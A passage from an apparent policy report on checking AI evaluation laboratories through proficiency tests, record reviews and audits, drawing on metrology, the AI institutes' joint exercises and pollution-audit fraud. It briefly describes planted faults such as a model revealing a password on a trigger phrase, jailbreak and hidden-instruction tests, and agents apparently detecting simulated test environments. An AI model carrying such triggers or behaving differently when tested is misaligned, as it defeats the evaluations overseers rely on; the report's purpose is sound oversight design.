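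The rule for withholding files on national security grounds should be narrow. If a ministry withholds a file that the reviewers drew, it should give a written reason, and the reviewers should draw another. The public report should state how many files the ministry withheld. Reviewers should rate any requirement they could not check as "not verified". ICAO counts missing evidence as a deficiency. That suits airlines' paperwork, but governments would probably reject it for intelligence work. Counting missing evidence as a pass would be worse, because a ministry could then improve its rating by classifying more files.

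A government might also let security-cleared reviewers from two trusted countries inspect the withheld file and tell other countries only whether it met the standard. The other countries would have to rely on those two countries' word, which is less than they would like. That is still better than having a government secretly check itself, as the Reagan administration did with its missile-defence tests.

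## Testing the testers on the same AI systems

A visiting reviewer can check that a laboratory made 20 attempts and scored them by the rules, but usually can't tell whether the score is right, because nobody else has tested the same model. In a proficiency test, several laboratories test the same item without seeing one another's results, and an organizer compares each result with a reference value, the best available estimate of the correct answer. This checks the testers, whereas NATO's test centres check ammunition.

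### How measurement institutes check one another

National measurement institutes keep their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage. In 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set up a Mutual Recognition Arrangement, under which the institutes compare their measurements and accept one another's calibration certificates. AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from the Japanese research institute that takes part, describes the aim as a secure technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation. By April 2015, 98 institutes had signed, and the arrangement covered another 152, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015). (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which publishes the results.)

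BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out how the most important comparisons work:

1. A committee of specialists chooses what to compare and names a pilot institute to run the comparison.
2. The pilot institute writes a protocol, which includes the method for calculating the reference value, and sends the item round the participants.
3. Each institute measures the item and reports a value with its uncertainty.
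4. The pilot institute compares the results with the reference value.
5. The committee approves the report, and BIPM publishes each institute's result under its name.

An institute generally can't withdraw after seeing that it did badly. If it thinks its result was unrepresentative, it can take part in a later comparison. The protocol doesn't have to prescribe how institutes measure, because the purpose is to compare what they can do with their own equipment and methods.

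The results limit what an institute may claim about itself. Each institute lists in a public database what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) requires these claims to be consistent with the technical evidence and to describe the service that customers normally get. Suppose an institute claims to measure a one-kilogram weight to within 0.05 milligrams, but a comparison puts its result 0.2 milligrams from the reference value (both figures are invented). The institute will probably have to improve its work or claim a larger uncertainty. Experts from its own region review the claim first, and then other regions can. If they ask for a revision, a negative vote from one region blocks the revised claim.

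Comparisons are the best evidence for an institute's claim, but reviewers also accept publications or a visit by other experts. Some listed capabilities have therefore never been directly compared.

The three invented countries that rely on a neighbour's cyberattack tests could use a similar list to find which comparison supports a claim such as "measures success rates on edition 1 of the test to within 10 percentage points".

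### Scoring a laboratory's result

Laboratories never agree exactly, so an organizer has to decide how large a difference matters. A common score is

E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²),

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference value, and *U* and *V* are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually the half-width of a 95% interval. If the absolute value of E is above 1, the two results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can reasonably explain.

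Suppose a laboratory reports that a model takes over the test network in 42% of attempts, with an uncertainty of 8 points. The reference value is 60%, with an uncertainty of 5. Then

E = (42 − 60) / √(8² + 5²) = −18 / 9.4 = −1.9.

The laboratory's result is too low to agree with the reference, and it makes the model look safer than it is. The table adds four more invented laboratories that tested the same model.

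| Laboratory | Result | E | Reading |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 58% ± 7 | −0.2 | Agrees |
| 2 | 64% ± 6 | 0.5 | Agrees |
| 3 | 42% ± 8 | −1.9 | Too low |
| 4 | 42% ± 20 | −0.9 | Agrees, but with a very wide uncertainty |
| 5 | 71% ± 6 | 1.4 | Too high, or better than the reference |

Laboratory 4 got the same result as Laboratory 3 but passes because it reported a larger uncertainty. This is fair as long as Laboratory 4 can't later claim to measure to within 8 points. A score should therefore always appear beside the uncertainty used to calculate it.

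The 20 attempts in the invented standard are too few for this kind of comparison. For a success rate near 42%, they leave an uncertainty of about 22 points, which would shrink E for Laboratory 3 to −0.8. Reducing the uncertainty to 8 points would take about 150 attempts. A proficiency test could require the extra attempts, since it happens much less often than ordinary testing.

One bad score is also weak evidence of a bad laboratory. Even a laboratory that does everything right will score outside the range from −1 to 1 about once in 20 comparisons. If all seven laboratories in the invented group did everything right, the chance of at least one bad score would be roughly 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). The organizer should repeat the comparison before drawing conclusions.

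### Samples with planted faults

Testing laboratories have to find problems as well as measure rates. To check whether they can, an organizer can send them models with known faults without saying what the faults are. One model might reveal a password whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Another might refuse to help with an attack when asked in English but agree when asked in Korean. The organizer could also plant a fault in the test itself, such as a missing file that makes one task impossible, to see whether the staff read the logs closely enough to notice.

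Suppose each laboratory gets five faulty models and must find at least four of the faults. If it finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Share of faults the laboratory normally finds | Chance of finding at least 4 of 5 | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
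| 90% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Five samples are enough to tell an excellent laboratory from a very poor one, but a mediocre laboratory still passes about a third of the time. Doubling the samples halves that chance but doubles the work. The calculation assumes that the faults are equally hard to find, and in practice one of the five may be obvious.

A laboratory could pass by reporting a fault in every model, so the organizer should include some sound models and count false alarms. The staff should also not know which models are part of the proficiency test. Ideally, some test models would arrive through the same channel as a developer's ordinary submissions, because a laboratory that recognizes a test may assign it to its best engineers.

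### The Network's three joint exercises

The international network of AI institutes has tested the same models together but has not yet run a proficiency test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three joint exercises the Network had published.

| Exercise | Subject | Models | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
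| October–November 2024 | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and cyberattack skills | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia |
| Published July 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and cyberattack skills | Unnamed | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

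The institutes designed the exercises to improve methods, not to grade countries. Australia took part in the third, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the main focus as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". Under the CIPM arrangement, such comparisons would probably count as pilot studies, which institutes use to work out how to measure something new. BIPM normally doesn't accept pilot studies alone as support for a claimed capability.

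**The first exercise** came closest to a comparison of laboratories because three institutes ran the same tests on the same model. Their results differed noticeably even though the tests were easy (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*).

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
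| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

(An F1 score combines how much of a correct answer the model gives with how much of what it gives is correct.)

The mathematics results differed because the institutes' software extracted the model's final answers differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. The three teams found these causes by sharing their code and logs, and then aligned the results. This was sensible in an exercise meant to improve methods. In a proficiency test, Singapore's first result of 89.9 would have counted, because another country would have relied on that figure if nobody had checked it.

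The reading results differed because the American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points above the British one, though no team made a mistake.

There was no reference value, but the CIPM arrangement allows for this. According to BIPM, a committee may decide in exceptional cases that a reference value is inappropriate, and institutes are then compared in pairs. The uncertainties in the table look like single standard errors, so they need to be roughly doubled before they go into the formula. This gives an E of about −9 for the British reading result against the American one. For mathematics, E is about −1, so even the aligned results were borderline.

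**The second exercise** was mainly about languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested protection against privacy violations, violent and non-violent crime, copyright violations and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

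Translation changed some of the questions. One prompt asked a model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that only means "copy". Another assumed that using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* without permission was illegal. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer there would have been harmless. Even a word-for-word translation therefore doesn't guarantee that two countries are running the same test.

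The exercise also compared a language-model grader with human reviewers. They disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In many of these cases, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader had treated the warning as sufficient.

In the Japanese data, human reviewers judged 111 of the two models' responses to one set of 400 prompts unacceptable. The grader caught only 52 of them, or 47%, and raised no false alarms. A laboratory that found planted faults at that rate would have about a 15% chance of finding at least four of five. The grader's true detection rate may be lower or higher, because the reviewers could see its verdicts while making their own. The Japanese team recommended hiding the verdicts, and the organizers of the third exercise kept them on a separate sheet.

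Britain led a smaller cybersecurity strand, in which it tested Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and a French set. Members could review the logs faster than in the first exercise because they had agreed on prompts and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating either strand's results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

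The third exercise was the largest, and the most relevant to the twelve countries because it tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks and another in about 23%. Grading was harder than in the second exercise. Automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader, and disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

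Models sometimes got safe results because they lacked ability. One model resisted malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A laboratory that exchanged only scores would have reported this result as evidence of good safeguards.

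In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks, varying one setting at a time. The choice of task set mattered most. The models solved about 68% and 57% of the easier set, but about 10% and 8% of the harder one. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process had almost no effect. Removing a tool also made little difference, partly because the models worked around it, for example by running Python code through the command line instead of the Python tool.

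Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. On the easier set, a search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Some models can work around such mistakes, so the errors don't invalidate every failure. But a laboratory that didn't read its logs would blame the model for the laboratory's own mistakes. According to AISI, Network members agree on reading logs as a quality check, even for evaluators with few resources.

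The second and third exercises provide little evidence about most of the laboratories, since the countries that led them also did most of the testing. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. They couldn't tell from the documents whether this was by choice, and they note that a missing record doesn't prove a country ran no models. A proficiency test would require each laboratory to run the models itself.

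### Why a model is harder to compare than a metal weight

A developer can update a commercial AI model overnight without changing its name, whereas a good steel kilogram changes very little on the way from Ottawa to Seoul. Even if the model stays fixed, results can depend on the hardware and on whether the host runs a compressed version, so laboratories in a comparison need the same file.

A model's outputs also vary between attempts at the same task. In the third exercise, one model attempted each of the 79 easier hacking tasks ten times, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two laboratories that tried each task only once could honestly get quite different scores. Repeating the tasks reduces the uncertainty in the overall success rate, but the improvement was small after about five attempts per task.

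Identical settings don't solve the problem, because a setting can suit one model and lower another's score. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier tasks by about 39% but had little effect on the other model. But if laboratories choose their own settings, differences in scores partly reflect their staff's skill, as they did in the reading test.

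An organizer can deal with this by running two comparisons. In the first, every laboratory uses the same prompts and settings, so a disagreement points to a fault in someone's software or scoring. In the second, each laboratory tries to get the best performance it can from the model, so the results also reflect the skill of its staff. The first testing exercise combined these comparisons, and the teams had to check code and transcripts to work out why their results differed.

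Skill also makes the reference value less certain. When laboratories weigh a kilogram, a result far above the reference value is as bad as one far below it. But the reference value for an AI model's ability may be only the best result anyone has achieved so far. Laboratory 5 in the invented table might have counted steps too generously, or it might have found a better way to prompt the model. If its logs support the higher score, the organizer should correct the reference value instead of marking the laboratory down.

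Test questions can also leak, and once they are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. The models can then answer from memory. Publishing the mass of a metal weight, by contrast, doesn't change the weight. The public questions in the Network's first exercise were good enough for comparing methods but would be a poor basis for judging laboratories year after year.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English alone in which an agent appeared to detect that its environment was simulated.

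### Who could supply the models, and how to keep them secret

National AI institutes could take turns preparing the test samples by modifying models that anyone can download. The institute that prepared the samples could not be tested in that round. Frontier developers have the strongest models and could most easily build in a fault, but a developer would know what the fault was and might be tempted to tell the laboratory that tests its products in its home country. National institutes have less reason to do this.

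Measurement institutes could help with the parts that have little to do with AI, because they already know how to run comparisons and certify reference materials, such as a solution with a known amount of lead. Under the CIPM rules, an institute that lists such a material must be able to assign its value itself, check that the samples are alike and stable, and take full responsibility for their quality. Checking that copies of a model file are identical is easy. Assigning a value to a model is harder, so at least two laboratories that aren't taking part in the round should test each model first. If neither can find a planted fault even with plenty of time, the fault is probably too obscure to be a fair test.

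For the twelve invented countries, one institute could build the samples, a second could check them, and a measurement institute could distribute them and collect the results. They could keep the answers secret by following these rules:

- Only a few named people know the faults, and none of them works for a laboratory in the round.
- Before the round begins, the organizer publishes a digital fingerprint of the answer list. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the answers but would no longer match if someone altered them.
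- Each laboratory gets its samples under different code names and in a different mix, so copying a neighbour's answers would usually produce mistakes.
- Laboratories submit their results and complete logs before they see anyone else's.
- The organizer publishes the faults afterwards and never uses them again.

If the builders modify a public model, a laboratory that recognizes the original could compare the two and find the fault without doing a proper evaluation. The builders should therefore make many harmless changes as well, or start from an unreleased model.

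Public models also tend to be weaker than the newest commercial ones, and a laboratory that tests them well may not draw out the full ability of a stronger model. At least one sample in each round should therefore come from a frontier developer, perhaps a recently retired model. Such a model would be too valuable, and possibly too dangerous, to send to seven laboratories, so they would need to use it through a secure connection. Whoever hosts the model could watch how each laboratory works, so a measurement institute would be a better host than the developer.

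The CIPM rules generally allow up to 18 months for an item to travel round the participants, partly because staff may have to carry it by hand and take it through customs. A round of an AI comparison could be quicker because the organizer could give every laboratory access on the same day, and might publish the results within three months. Each laboratory's listed capabilities could then expire after a year unless it took part in another round.

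## Detecting adoption on paper from a country's own records

Reviewers might visit a country every two years and laboratories might compare their results once a year, but the country continually produces budgets, staff lists, test registers and minutes for its own purposes. An analyst in the secretariat of the twelve invented countries could read many of these without a visit. A government would struggle to fake three years of invoices, logs and complaints about broken software, because they would all have to agree with one another.

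### Seven signs

Each sign below is a reason to ask a question, but none proves that a country has adopted a standard only on paper, because a country that does the work properly can show any of them.

| Stage | Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The law copies the standard, and no local procedure exists | The ministry copied the text to avoid changing its meaning, and the procedure is an internal document | The laboratory's working instructions, with their revision dates |
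| Preparation | No budget line or staff | A larger agency pays, or the country relies on a neighbour's laboratory | Payroll and computing invoices, or the neighbour's written consent |
| Testing | No test files | No developer released a frontier model there, or another laboratory holds the files | The list of releases, or the other laboratory's register |
| Testing | No failed tests | Developers fix their models before submitting them | Results from first submissions, including models that developers withdrew |
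| Testing | Results bunched just inside a limit | Developers aim for the limit and stop there | Raw logs and a repeat test |
| Use | No result ever changed a decision | No result was bad enough, or the developer fixed the problem after a phone call | Minutes, letters to developers, and a comparison of the tested and released versions |
| Use | Nobody has reviewed the country's reservations | The reason for them still applies | A dated memo from someone with the power to withdraw them |

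Copied legal text is probably the weakest of these signs, since copying is a sensible way to write a law that must match eleven others. The laboratory's instructions are better evidence. If nobody has changed them in two years, perhaps nobody has used them, because people who run a test soon find that a step is missing or a command no longer works.

Vacant posts are easy to misread because they can have several causes. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. The central government blamed slow approval for recruitment, a lack of suitable candidates and a lack of applications. Job advertisements, with their dates and salaries, would help a reviewer tell whether a post was vacant because nobody wanted it or because the board hadn't tried to fill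 it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and files a report with the state's pollution control board. Under the original system, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The other rules looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

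Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomized trial of 473 factories. About half kept the old rules. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
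- Engineering colleges made unannounced repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated the measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at 7% of these factories, but the repeat measurements found it above the limit at 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

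The auditors' dust readings also bunched suspiciously just inside the limit.

| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The repeat measurements did not bunch, which rules out two innocent explanations for the bunching in the original ones. If factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit where most factories already were, the repeat measurements would have bunched as well.

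Other records also showed signs of problems. Factories under the old rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board itself thought the reports were unreliable, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing better firms. Average factory pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

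Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

Random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks were meant to stop paper compliance. The state's pollution board approved them in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. India's national audit rules of 2025 forbid auditors from having ties to the industries they audit. But companies may still hire auditors, and Mongabay India reports that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

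### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

A reviewer often has nothing to compare a country's figures with, so they have to look for oddities in the figures themselves. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) did this in *Effortless Perfection* with self-reported air pollution data from Chinese cities for 2001 to 2010.

A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index stayed below 100. The number of such days affected officials' performance ratings. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic monitors got full marks for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days. An official whose city narrowly missed the cut-off therefore had a reason to adjust the figure.

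If nobody adjusts the figures, days just above the cut-off should be about as common as days just below it. An earlier version, Ghanem and Zhang (2013), describes the test, which estimates

θ = ln(*f*₊) − ln(*f*₋),

where *f*₋ and *f*₊ are the densities of daily readings just below and just above the cut-off. If readings just below are 1.5 times as common (an invented figure), θ is −0.41. A clearly negative value means that some days just above the cut-off seem to be missing. The size of θ also depends on the shape of the distribution, so it is a poor measure of how much a city cheated.

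For coarse particles, the main pollutant, 61 cities, or 55% of those tested, showed a significant break. In the published version, the share is about half. At Ghanem and Zhang's 5% significance level, five or six cities would show a break by chance even if every city reported honestly. They also tested two cut-offs that had no official meaning and found almost no breaks there.

Cities could legitimately get more days below the blue-sky cut-off of 100 by closing factories for a while, but no city can control its air finely enough to produce a sharp break at exactly that value. Some of the manipulation may have exploited a rule that a daily average for particles needed only 12 hours of valid data, which let a city blame faulty equipment and discard its worst hours.

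Ghanem and Zhang also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. They found suspicious differences mostly on clear days with little wind, when residents had less reason to doubt the official figure. They call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent pollution measurements for most of the cities. The break test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this would not create a break.

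Later evidence supports the suspicion. When China replaced self-reporting with automatic monitors, reported pollution rose, but Greenstone, He and colleagues found that satellite measurements showed no change in the actual air quality at that time. Automatic records, however, are accurate only if the instrument works properly. In Xi'an, authorities arrested five environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, among other sabotage, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). An AI laboratory could similarly leave a broken tool in the test network, so that the model scored badly even though the logs were complete and authentic.

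The break test would be hard to use on AI results. Ten years of daily figures give more than 3,600 readings per city, whereas the invented laboratories test at most nine models a year. With 20 attempts per model, scores also move in steps of five percentage points, so some bunching is unavoidable. If the twelve countries later set a release limit at two takeovers in 20 attempts and several models scored exactly two, a reviewer would learn more from repeating those tests than from any statistic.

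### Evaluators that developers choose or pay

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers can learn what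 the evaluators could not examine.

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings, have no other significant business with the developer, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

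These are sensible rules, but Gujarat's experience suggests they won't be enough by themselves. The state already limited how long an auditor could serve one factory and threatened to decertify auditors who cheated, yet false reports were still routine. The trial went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory and having someone else repeat the measurements. The open letter includes neither measure, so a developer could meet all its conditions and still invite back only the evaluators it found agreeable.

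In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the related complaint that AEF-1, an independence standard the letter cites as an example, doesn't cover pending job offers and can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. National laboratories that rely on voluntary agreements, such as the UK's AISI, face the same pressure even though developers don't pay them.

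Few organizations can test a frontier model, and they publish their results under their own names, so they have more to lose from a false report than a small firm that audits textile factories in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but add that in the United States it hasn't reliably kept reporting honest without regulation. AI evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, which is a reason to assign each evaluator to a developer for several years at a time.

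The twelve countries could adapt the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. For each model, their secretariat would pick a laboratory at random from outside the developer's home country and pay it from a common fund. A second laboratory would repeat one test in five. With nine models a year, about two tests would be repeated, which would cost €400,000 a year at the invented price of €200,000 per test.

### Forty tests without a failure

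A laboratory that never finds a problem may be testing badly. Suppose that an invented laboratory has tested 40 models and none has failed, meaning that none scored badly enough to need a decision about its release. If each model independently had at least a 10% chance of failing, the probability of no failures would be at most

0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The 1.5% is the probability that a competent laboratory would have such a clean record, and it rests on assumptions that may easily be wrong. The probability that a laboratory with such a record is competent is a different figure, because it also depends on how common bad laboratories are.

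| Possible mistake | Changed assumption | Probability of no failures |
|---|---|---:|
| Dependent tests | The 40 models are ten models in four versions each, and all versions of a model pass or fail together | 35% |
| Biased sample | Developers hold back models they expect to fail, so only 2% of those submitted should fail | 45% |
| Guessed rate | Only 5% of models should fail | 13% |

The best source for the 10% is probably other laboratories' results for the same models. If they found four failures among the 40, the reviewer can ask about those four and no longer needs the calculation. Another difficulty is that a laboratory testing nine models a year would need more than four years to test 40, and the last models it tested would have little in common with the first.

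### Adding up the signs

Suppose that 30% of countries adopt a standard only on paper, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 countries, 24 of the 30 paper adopters would show the sign, and so would 14 of the other 70. The probability that a country with the sign has adopted only on paper is therefore 24/38, or 63%. A second, independent sign with the same rates would raise it to

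(0.3 × 0.8²) / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.192 / 0.220 = 87%.

Signs are often dependent because they share a cause. For example, a laboratory that lost its files in a computer failure can show neither test files nor failed tests. If the second sign always accompanies the first, the probability stays at 63%. If the second sign instead appears in 90% of the paper adopters that show the first, and in 60% of the other countries that show it, the probability rises only to 72%.

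Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI testing, and the answer changes a good deal with the guess.

| Assumed rates | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 63% | 87% |
| Only 10% of countries adopt on paper | 31% | 64% |
| Each sign appears in 40% of the other countries | 46% | 63% |

Past cases give biased estimates of the rates because investigators mostly examine countries they already distrust. They learn what paper adopters' files look like but seldom see how untidy an honest country's files can be, so they will probably underestimate the rate for honest countries. The secretariat could correct this by also checking a few countries at random, though twelve countries will never supply enough cases for precise figures.

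Even if the original rates are right, 13% of the countries with two signs are innocent. A falsely accused government may stop sharing files, and others will notice that a laboratory that carefully recorded its mistakes got into more trouble than one that kept no record. Publishing a score based on the signs would also encourage governments to manipulate them. For example, a laboratory could fail one unimportant model a year to get a better score. The signs are best used privately, to decide which country to question first.

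### From a question to a finding

The time limits in this sequence are suggestions.

1. **Query.** The secretariat writes privately to the country's contact person, describes the record that looks odd and asks for an explanation within ten working days. It should not offer a theory. Many queries will end here, for example when a neighbour turns out to hold the files.
2. **Request for files.** If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, reviewers ask for the records that would settle it. They choose the tests by lot and ask for the original files, because a summary written after the query proves little.
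3. **Repeat test.** A second laboratory tests the same version of the model, with the same tools and computing time. Developers must therefore keep old versions available.
4. **Right of reply.** The government and its laboratory see all the evidence and have 15 working days to answer. They may ask a third laboratory to repeat the test.
5. **Finding.** Reviewers state whether the country met the requirement, did not meet it, or could not be checked, and publish the reply alongside.

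The repeat test is the most expensive step and the easiest to misinterpret. OpenAI points out that the setup around a model, which it calls the harness, can change how the model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. As in a proficiency test, the second laboratory should therefore run the first laboratory's setup before trying a better one. A large gap between the two laboratories' results on that setup suggests a false or careless report.

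Secrecy need not prevent a repeat test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Both sides first approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of Google's computers. The model's weights and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave in encrypted form. This kept the questions secret from Google during the test and the weights secret from AVERI. The test used single prompts, so a cyberattack test involving a network of computers would be harder to run this way.

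The finding should describe what the laboratory did and leave out motives, which the files seldom show. A government can correct or dispute a finding such as "The laboratory reported 20 attempts on each of three models and made six." The finding should not accuse the government of pretending to comply, since an engineer may have run out of computing time after six attempts and been afraid to say so. If the evidence clears the country, the secretariat should tell it in writing and also tell every other government that knew about the query.

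## Rewards for compliance and costs for non-compliance

A finding that a laboratory made six attempts instead of 20 has little effect unless other governments respond to it. They will find it easier to choose a response if they agreed on the options before they knew which country would face them. The table lists five, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What it involves | Cause it suits | When to go further |
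|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Lent engineers, computing time, or a ruling on an unclear clause | Lack of capacity, or an honest misreading | The country turns down the help, or takes it and still does not test |
| Dated correction plan | The government promises an act, a date and a piece of evidence for each fault | Faults that the government admits | It misses two dates in a row |
| Publication | The secretariat publishes the missed dates | Low priority, or one ministry blocking another | Nothing changes within six months |
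| Loss of rights | Other countries stop accepting its test results, and it loses its vote on new editions | Repeated or concealed failure | Its untested models keep reaching other markets |
| Restricted market access | Other countries refuse models that lack an accepted test | A government or developer that gains by skipping the test | |

In the invented group of twelve, the first two responses should always be enough for the two countries that can't staff a laboratory. The country that exempts its own developer may well face all five, and publication may even please voters there who are proud of the company.

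If a laboratory's scores are wrong, other countries should stop relying on them immediately, because wrong scores can hide a dangerous model whether or not the error was honest. They can call this a suspension and lift it when the laboratory passes a repeat test. Similarly, a government with good evidence that a particular model is dangerous should keep it off the market without waiting for another government to miss a deadline.

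Taking away a country's vote is an easy penalty to impose, but that country may be the one that knows why a clause is unworkable. It should therefore keep the right to speak and submit comments.

### Accepting one another's chemical tests

The best reward for running a test properly is that nobody asks for it again. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results produced in another, and chemical regulators have done this for decades. A 1981 decision of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, requires members to accept one another's safety data, and a 1989 decision covers how they check laboratories, according to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*. The OECD sets three conditions:

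1. The laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.
2. A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. The OECD has evaluated that programme and passed it.

If a laboratory in Brazil meets these conditions when it tests a pesticide, Japan must accept the data, but it may still decide that the pesticide is too dangerous to sell. Much of the enforcement probably comes from the third condition. If a government let its inspections lapse, its laboratories would risk losing foreign customers, and they would complain to the minister long before the OECD did.

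APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* reports a 2019 analysis that put the yearly benefits of the OECD's work on chemical safety at €317.9 million and the costs at €8.8 million, a net saving of about €309 million. The analysis also estimated that companies use 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. The analysts surveyed governments and companies, and concluded that without mutual acceptance of data, a second country would reject 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides, so companies would have to repeat those tests.

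The total is less certain than it appears because it depends on what people in the industry believe would happen without the system. It also includes savings from common paperwork as well as from accepted data. Estimated savings had grown by 75% since the 2010 analysis, partly because the newer analysis counted biocides for the first time. But the estimated benefits are 36 times the costs, so they would still exceed the costs even if the estimate were much too high.

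### Why security certificates lost some of their reach

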